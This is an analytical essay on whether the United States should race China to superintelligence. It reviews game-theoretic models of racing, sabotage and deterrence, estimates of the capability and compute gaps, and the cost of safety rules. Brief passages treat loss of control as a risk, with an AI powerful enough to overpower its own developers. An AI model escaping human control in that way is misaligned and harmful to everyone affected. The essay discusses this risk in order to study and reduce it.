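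Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is behind. If the Americans keep control of it, they can dominate China. If they lose control, China may be destroyed along with everyone else. China's leaders have every reason to prevent both, so they will try to stop the project. They could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort to missiles. The United States would have the same options against a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in it, and want to make it more stable, for example by having states say in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

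A government project would be an especially good target. It would be hard to hide, because data centres on that scale are visible from space, and China would learn from the announcement exactly what the United States was trying to do.

In a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner predicts that each side will be strongly tempted to knock out the other's data centres before either gains a permanent lead. He wants the clusters on American soil and protected against attack, and one purpose of the deal he proposes with China is to prevent a last-ditch strike. But China is supposed to accept the deal because it knows it is about to lose, which is also when it would have the strongest reason to attack.

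The best reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors is that the threat may not be believable. Everyone would know if nuclear missiles had been launched, but nobody knows which training run would be the last safe one, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not show up on a satellite image. Amodei similarly warns that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never present "a clear moment" that called for a nuclear response. A Chinese president would have to order an attack on a nuclear-armed country because of a guess about software. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since its owners could keep copies of their models elsewhere.

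Still, even a modest chance that China would bomb a data centre means the plan for a decisive American lead carries a risk of war that Aschenbrenner's arithmetic about months leaves out. The entente strategy is less provocative because it has no single site to destroy, but it also aims at military superiority over China and tries to cut off the chips China needs. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, warns that treating AGI as something one side wins raises the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner had the same fear, and compared the situation to having nearly all the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

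### A democracy that abuses its lead

Both plans also assume that the United States can be trusted with this much power. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, attacked Amodei's essay on this point. The writer says that Amodei describes the terrible things AI will let governments do, then helps to hand it to the world's most powerful military, under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. The writer also calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

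Amodei's list of dangerous actors is a partial answer, because it includes democracies, and he says their safeguards are already eroding in some places. He supports new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He would also point out that the comparison with China still matters, because American voters, unlike Chinese citizens, can remove a government that abuses AI. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead, as long as elections keep working. But the danger he describes is that AI lets a few people act without everyone else's cooperation, and a government in that position might not leave office after losing an election.

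Aschenbrenner has less of an answer. He says the government must take charge "regardless of the Administration", and he hopes "dearly" that Americans can rely on the wisdom of those who wrote their constitution. He prefers democracy because free societies can find and correct their mistakes, and he doesn't claim to know that American values are the right ones. But other countries also help correct a country's mistakes, and a United States that could easily disarm anyone would have much less reason to listen to them.

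To remedy this, he proposes sharing control with allies, on the model of the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. The precedent is not very encouraging. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the secret agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. By early 1948 Britain had given up its right of consent.

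## When racing makes sense, according to formal models

Whether a democracy should race depends on how much racing improves its chance of coming first, how much danger it adds, and how bad the rival's victory would be. Essays like Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's discuss these factors one at a time, which makes it hard to tell how much each affects the conclusion. Several researchers have combined them in small mathematical models. The models differ on whether racing is rational, mostly because of a few assumptions that are easy to find once they are written down.

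### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work starts from. It has n teams, which could be companies or countries. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

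A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and cutting safety does little to help a team win. Suppose there are n teams with safety level s and enmity e, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, x, raises its chance of winning by about x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers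 its expected payoff by x/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

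"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2 (μ measures how much capability matters), the risk is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. Making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own, but only when enmity is low and capability matters little.

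The version with public knowledge also gives some support to Amodei and Aschenbrenner. In it, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1, so a longer lead increases safety. But halving e increases safety as much as doubling the lead. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, while speeches that call a Chinese victory intolerable raise e.

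### A worked example

A simpler sum shows what a country facing one rival has to weigh. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let w be the chance that the democratic side wins, p the chance of catastrophe if it does, and r the chance of catastrophe if the rival wins. A safe world led by the democratic side is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a safe world led by the rival is worth v, which does the same job as 1 − e in the Armstrong model. The value of a policy is then:

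w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − r)v

Suppose racing gives the democratic side a 90% chance of winning with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and slowing down gives it a 70% chance with a 10% risk. Suppose also that an American-led world is worth 1, a Chinese-led world is worth v, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the rival is exactly as careful as the democratic side at each pace, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 × v, or 0.72 + 0.08v, and slowing down is worth 0.63 + 0.27v. Racing is better only if v is below about 0.47, meaning a Chinese-led world would be less than half as good as an American-led one.

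| Assumption | Value of racing | Value of slowing | Racing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's risk equals one's own at each pace | 0.72 + 0.08v | 0.63 + 0.27v | v is below about 0.47 |
| The rival's risk is 0.5 at either pace | 0.72 + 0.05v | 0.63 + 0.15v | v is below 0.9 |
| The rival's risk is 0.5, and racing raises one's own risk to 0.4 | 0.54 + 0.05v | 0.63 + 0.15v | Never, for v from 0 to 1 |
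| The rival's risk is 0.5, and it speeds up in response, so racing gives only a 75% chance of winning | 0.60 + 0.125v | 0.63 + 0.15v | Never, for v from 0 to 1 |

The case for racing is much stronger if the rival is careless. If China had a 50% chance of losing control of its AI, even someone who thought a Chinese-led world would be nearly as good as an American-led one should want America to race. Anthropic's figures on Chinese labs' safety testing therefore matter more to its argument than they might seem to.

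But the answer is even more sensitive to how much danger racing adds at home. Raising the risk from one's own hurried project from 20% to 40% makes slowing better even at v = 0, where a Chinese-led world is as bad as extinction. At v = 0, racing is worth it only if that risk stays below 30%. So two people can agree about how bad the Chinese Communist Party is and still disagree about racing, because one thinks a hurried project would be twice as dangerous as the other does. Racing also has to improve the odds of winning substantially. If the rival speeds up too and the chance of winning stays below about 79%, slowing is better at every v from 0 to 1.

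People also use different values of v without noticing. A government that cares only about its own survival might set v near 0, since either conquest or extinction would end it. Someone who works on AI for the sake of humanity can't easily set v that low, because people in a Chinese-led world would still be alive and might one day be free. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling fears that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "the final curtain on mankind".

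### How much danger racing adds

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons people want to race also make racing dangerous. They derive three dangers from two premises that supporters of an all-out race already accept: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and care most about their own survival.

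One danger is war, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also saw. China would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win the race, but then it would have to be close behind, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

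Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. A decisive advantage would also probably require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a sudden jump would leave little time to find out whether the old control methods still work. The last danger is that whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters that the country had over its enemies.

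This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who needs both premises, but less well against someone who only wants the United States to stay generally ahead in technology. Katzke and Futerman distinguish that position from a race to superintelligence. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit, but not that it would be more dangerous than letting China win.

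Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give more reasons why haste would raise p. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a company under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from finding it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Even perfect control of AI would not remove the other risks they list, including misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Addressing these risks requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which people can't speed up at will.

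They accept that safety researchers may need more capable systems, to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development might also slow safety research. If that effect is large, the gap between p when racing and p when slowing could be small, but nobody has measured it well.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the obvious danger that the United States could lose a race it had provoked. On war, they point out that AI is harder to measure than planes and missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. But they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack in time. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

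They also suggest giving away safety research, which would help whether or not America races. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked example, cutting the rival's risk from 0.5 to 0.3 makes both policies better for any v above 0. It also weakens the case for racing, which is then the better policy only if v is below about 0.64, instead of 0.9.

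### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

So far the rival's choice has been more or less fixed. In a game, each side's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. People who say a race is inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that it won't. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum for the prisoner's dilemma and from Katzke and Futerman for the trust dilemma.

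| Payoff to one side | Neither races | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The important difference is whether a country would rather build superintelligence alone or have nobody build it. Aschenbrenner would rather America built it. Katzke and Futerman think a country racing alone would still face war, loss of control and tyranny at home, so they give that outcome a payoff of only 2.

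In a trust dilemma, inspections don't have to be perfect. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is valued at 10, which is only an illustrative number. If it were worth 3, a government would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

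Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added risk. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. The winner might need to be far ahead to dominate anyone, and a rival could steal its models. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

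That is true only in the strict sense. With these numbers, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better, by 1 to 0, if its rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race. The game is a real trust dilemma only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think it is, including the extra benefits of cooperation and the possibility that extinction is far worse than a rival's dominance, but without these additions the table doesn't show a real trust dilemma.

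### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that states would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. In its model, two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing for maximum safety. Unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows a catastrophe to be several times as bad as victory is good.

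According to the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. This assumes fairly little uncertainty about who would win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, the careful leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it, which is the case hawks worry about. The "moratorium" in this model is mild, since one of the states still wins in the end.

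*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite result. When a catastrophe would hit both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out. The players then deploy AI even when they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

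Something similar happens in the worked example. If the risk is the same whoever wins and however fast they go, say 90%, the expected value of both policies is multiplied by 0.1. Both are then terrible, but racing is still better at any v below 1.

The two results depend on different assumptions about the rival. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan points out that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's own model the race is already under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. So if China can still be influenced, evidence of danger should help, as Amodei hoped when he told people who want a pause to produce such evidence. If China can't be influenced, Tan predicts that even a serious accident would change nothing,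 because the prize for coming first would remain. Tan proposes sharing the prize or penalizing whoever deploys unsafe AI.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can observe and respond to each other over time. Each firm can speed up, slow down or stop whenever it likes. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, and the danger grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of it. In this model, pacing means developing AI no faster than safety research allows. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

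If the hazard rate, a single measure of the danger, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, so they race. Between that threshold and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Greater danger restrains a firm in this model because the leader's own speed determines the level of danger. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier.

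Pacing is harder if firms hide their strongest AI models, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. In the Armstrong model, where ignorance is safest, teams choose once and can't respond to what they see. Knowing what the rival has is useful for enforcing an agreement, but without one it may just show each side how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh built their model for firms and think it might also apply to the United States and China.

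### What defenders of racing can answer

Defenders of racing can object that a country doesn't have to choose between racing and slowing down. Aschenbrenner wanted America to race first and then use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety. In the worked example, this would combine the 90% chance of winning with the 10% risk of catastrophe, and racing would be better at every v from 0 to 1, provided the rival's risk was above 10%. If this plan works, most of the arguments above fail, because they assume that racing makes one's own AI more dangerous.

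Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan would require China to let America pull ahead and Washington to choose to spend its lead on safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do. An American monopoly might also produce a dictator at home. These doubts are about whether the plan would be carried out, so better controls on the companies and the government could in principle address them.

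Defenders can also argue that a trust dilemma requires both players to fear the same thing. If American leaders fear losing control of AI and Chinese leaders don't, China has a reason to race whatever America does. America's best response is then to race too, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence. The state expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to below 10%.

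Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does. They think this won't happen, because rivals race partly in response to each other. But a defender of racing who believes China will race regardless can accept most of their paper and still reject its conclusion.

### What the models cannot show

The models' conclusions depend on input numbers that the models can't test. Roussel and his co-authors chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers' opinions about something that hasn't happened. Most of the payoffs in the other papers only rank outcomes. The agreement among the critics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung is an author of three of these papers, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists among its authors two employees of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

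The worked example also omits the option of countries working together to build the means to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they consider loss of control the "default" outcome if superintelligence comes soon. They also list seven things an American national project would have to get right, such as keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing a seizure of power at home, and a single p hides most of these. If each had an independent 90% chance of going right, the chance of all seven going right would be less than half.

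Countries aren't single players either. Presidents think about elections, and companies in the same country compete with one another. A researcher who joins a frontier company probably changes America's chance of beating China very little, and may do more to help that company beat its American competitors. Even a researcher who is sure that the country should race would therefore need a further argument for taking the job.

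The models also can't show whether China would keep racing if America slowed down, which is a factual question about what the Chinese government wants and can do. Tan assumes China would, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it unlikely.

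## Whether China is racing and how far behind it is

Several Chinese companies build models close to the American frontier, and the Chinese government has said since 2017 that it wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the strong form of the race argument also requires that China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else.

### What Beijing and the companies want

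Beijing's main AI policy aims to get people to use AI. The State Council's AI+ Initiative, from August 2025, targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and doesn't make AGI a goal. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, continues the initiative. Anthropic, which considers China a serious rival, also describes AI+ as a way to get advanced AI into China's economy and government. These published plans don't rule out a secret AGI programme, but they guide spending by officials across China.

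Andrew Lohn reached a similar conclusion in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to the commission that had asked for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024. Lohn leads a team at the Georgetown think tank where some architects of the chip controls had worked. He said American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, whatever it takes, hoping for AI that improves itself and gives them a runaway advantage. He said China is trying to "maximize reach" with free models that are good enough for most purposes, and he warned against assuming that the Chinese share America's "fixation on being at the bleeding edge".

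One of Lohn's reasons is that China turns down technology that a country racing desperately would accept. Its internet censorship keeps out American AI services. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Lohn thinks the Communist Party would rather put up with a shortage than depend on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis. Chinese companies are less willing to wait and have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips.

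In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help Chinese developers survive heavy losses. This is a lot of state support, but nobody has shown that China is pooling its chips in a single AGI project.

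Some of the companies do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has long called it the company's aim, and Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, says it has the same aim. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the goal beyond it. Wu also sells cloud computing, so his speech deserves the same suspicion as an American executive's. Alibaba also plans to spend much less than the largest American companies. In testimony to the House select committee, Kyle Chan put its planned AI investment at over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

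The blogger Scott Alexander combines these facts into a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". According to his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind, keep the gap from growing by smuggling and copying, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. Alexander says that the Chinese, with Liang as a notable exception, "don't really believe" in superintelligence, since they would be much more worried about being two years behind if they did. The inference is plausible, but a government might also accept second place because it has no choice, and Alexander says his account comes mostly from personal conversations.

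### The "dangerous fiction" and how it could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the chapter "The most dangerous fiction", is the most forceful critic of the race story. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They largely agree, pointing out that neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The US hasn't raced consistently either, since it keeps loosening its chip controls.

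Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the public evidence for a Chinese state sprint is poor. But Chinese companies may still want AGI, and his critics' case doesn't depend on finding a state plan for it. DeepSeek could build something very dangerous without any instructions from Beijing, and the Party could then take control of it. The evidence about secrecy is also changing. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves. The labs may have commercial reasons, but a country that had started to race would also take these steps.

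A race can start because one side believes it is already under way. Suppose American officials decide that China is racing to build superintelligence. They cut off its supply of chips, speed up their own projects and talk about military dominance. Chinese officials who had thought of AI mainly as a way to modernise factories now have to ask whether the Americans know something they don't. If they respond with a crash programme, the Americans will take it as proof that they were right. As in the trust dilemma, this can happen even if both governments are honest and want to avoid a race.

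In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that China would have a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that it hadn't yet. A widely read essay calling for an American project to win could well help wake it up. Hawks could reply that China will respond to what American AI can do, however Americans talk about it. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. If demonstrations like that are enough to start a race, gentler language in Washington wouldn't prevent one, though slower development might.

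### How many months behind

People usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. A lag of eight months means that the best Chinese model today is about as good as the best American model was eight months ago. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies built every model that set a new record.

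The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using a method borrowed from school exams. The method treats each model as a student with an unknown ability θ and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was level with that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

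DeepSeek's own figures put DeepSeek V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate differs because it used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that aren't public, so developers can't train on them. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

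Percentage gaps between US and Chinese models are nearly useless for measuring how far behind China is, because each figure depends on which tests went into it. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called about 3% the lowest on record. If both countries' models score above 95% on a test, the gap will look tiny even if the models differ greatly at harder work.

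| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Release dates of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, which has similar overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Release dates of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which has similar hacking ability | About 4 months |

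The July figures come from subtracting the release dates in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so they are rougher than the DeepSeek figure. Companies release models in jumps, and scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a laggard usually falls between two of the leader's earlier models. Counting from the weaker of the two gives a longer gap, and fitting smooth trend lines avoids having to choose between them.

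If the leader speeds up, its lead in months can shrink even though the follower is no closer in ability. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months or eight index points behind the best closed ones. At the frontier's average pace, which Epoch estimates at 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. Progress had probably been faster than average, so the same gain took only four months.

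In July 2026 many people thought the gap had disappeared. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's previous flagship in a popular ranking of chatbot answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Within a week, British and American government testers had tried out the model's hacking ability. They published the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

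The House report argues that it is no longer safe to assume China is six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is a Zhipu model from September 2026. An American developer found that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old, so the old assumption was wrong by about a month. The difference in access is more worrying, because Anthropic had let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, while anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

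The gap could widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. Most of these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so they are weak evidence of how far ahead the most advanced American work is.

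### How large the compute gap is

The gap in compute is much larger, but estimates of it vary even more. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted AI chips instead of computing power and expected 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025. American chips are better on average, so this ratio understates the gap in compute.

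| Estimate | What it counts | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI chips at the end of 2025, whatever their quality | About 3 to 1 |
| RAND, May 2025 | Total compute capacity | About 6 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | Total AI compute | About 9 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, citing the Institute for Progress | Compute added during 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 to 1 |
| The same projection | Compute added during 2026, with no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
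| Anthropic | Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | 25 to 1 |

Anthropic's figure comes from an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is a good measure of how badly Chinese chipmaking is doing, but not of how much computing power Chinese AI companies can use, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use stockpiled, smuggled and rented American chips. Anthropic also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

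### Why a short lag and a large compute gap can both be real

One reason America can have nine times the compute but models only half a year ahead is that training a frontier model takes only a fraction of a company's compute, as RAND points out. The rest goes on serving customers and running experiments. A country with far fewer chips can still do a few big training runs, but it has less compute left for trying new ideas or giving millions of people access to the result.

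American compute is also divided among competing companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Comparisons with smaller Chinese firms show bigger gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

Extra compute also adds less and less to a lead. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one or two years of progress. If equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, an advantage of 3.5 times is worth a little over half as much, or roughly 6 to 13 months. This crude calculation mixes two people's estimates, but the result is close to the lag that Epoch and CAISI measured.

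Distillation, or copying a rival model's outputs, can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. Anthropic says that labs in China create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs, and that a former ByteDance researcher called the practice a shortcut. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. Lohn isn't sure that American law forbids distillation. The House report says that much of China's apparent progress rests on it, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saves. The American companies making these accusations also compete with the Chinese labs. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 often costs less to run than a comparable American model suggests that Chinese engineers are doing more than copying.

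Chinese companies get access to advanced chips in several ways. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This can be legal, because export controls cover selling chips to China but not renting them out elsewhere. Estimates of China's own compute may therefore miss some of what its companies use.

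A follower that depends on copying will find it much harder to overtake than to keep up. If Chinese models learn partly from American ones, slowing the American frontier would also slow China, contrary to the usual fear that China would carry on regardless. How much China would slow depends on how important copying is. Chinese labs can also invent things themselves, and a spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would let them catch up at once.

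The compute gap may matter more in the future than it has so far. As AI systems do more AI research, a company with more chips can run more of them and more experiments. If this produces the lasting lead that Anthropic expects, America's position is stronger than China's current lag of several months suggests.

### What caution would cost

Alexander tries to estimate how much safety rules would shrink the American lead. He considers two state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. On those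 figures, testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for the next round of rules. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them. By his own conversion of compute into time, America's lead would shrink by less than a week.

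Smuggling reduces America's lead far more than safety rules would. In the projection Alexander cites, it cuts America's advantage over China in new compute from 31 times to 10, and selling China advanced chips directly could cut it to about two. He finds it strange that some people who say safety rules would lose the race, such as David Sacks, also want to sell China the chips. Sacks could answer that he wants the world to run on American technology, but that is a different race from the one America would supposedly lose because of a 1% cost.

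Some rules might even help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft, and better protection guards against Chinese spies as well as escaped AI. Alexander worries more about laws like Colorado's, which imposes duties on every school, hospital and small business that uses AI to make decisions. If China hopes to win by using AI more widely, rules that discourage people from using it could do more damage than rules about training it.

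Alexander's estimate is convincing for the laws he discusses, but it doesn't apply to a long pause like the six-month one in Dario Amodei's example. And because he measures the cost mainly in money, he could overlook a rule that costs little to follow but delays a finished model for months.

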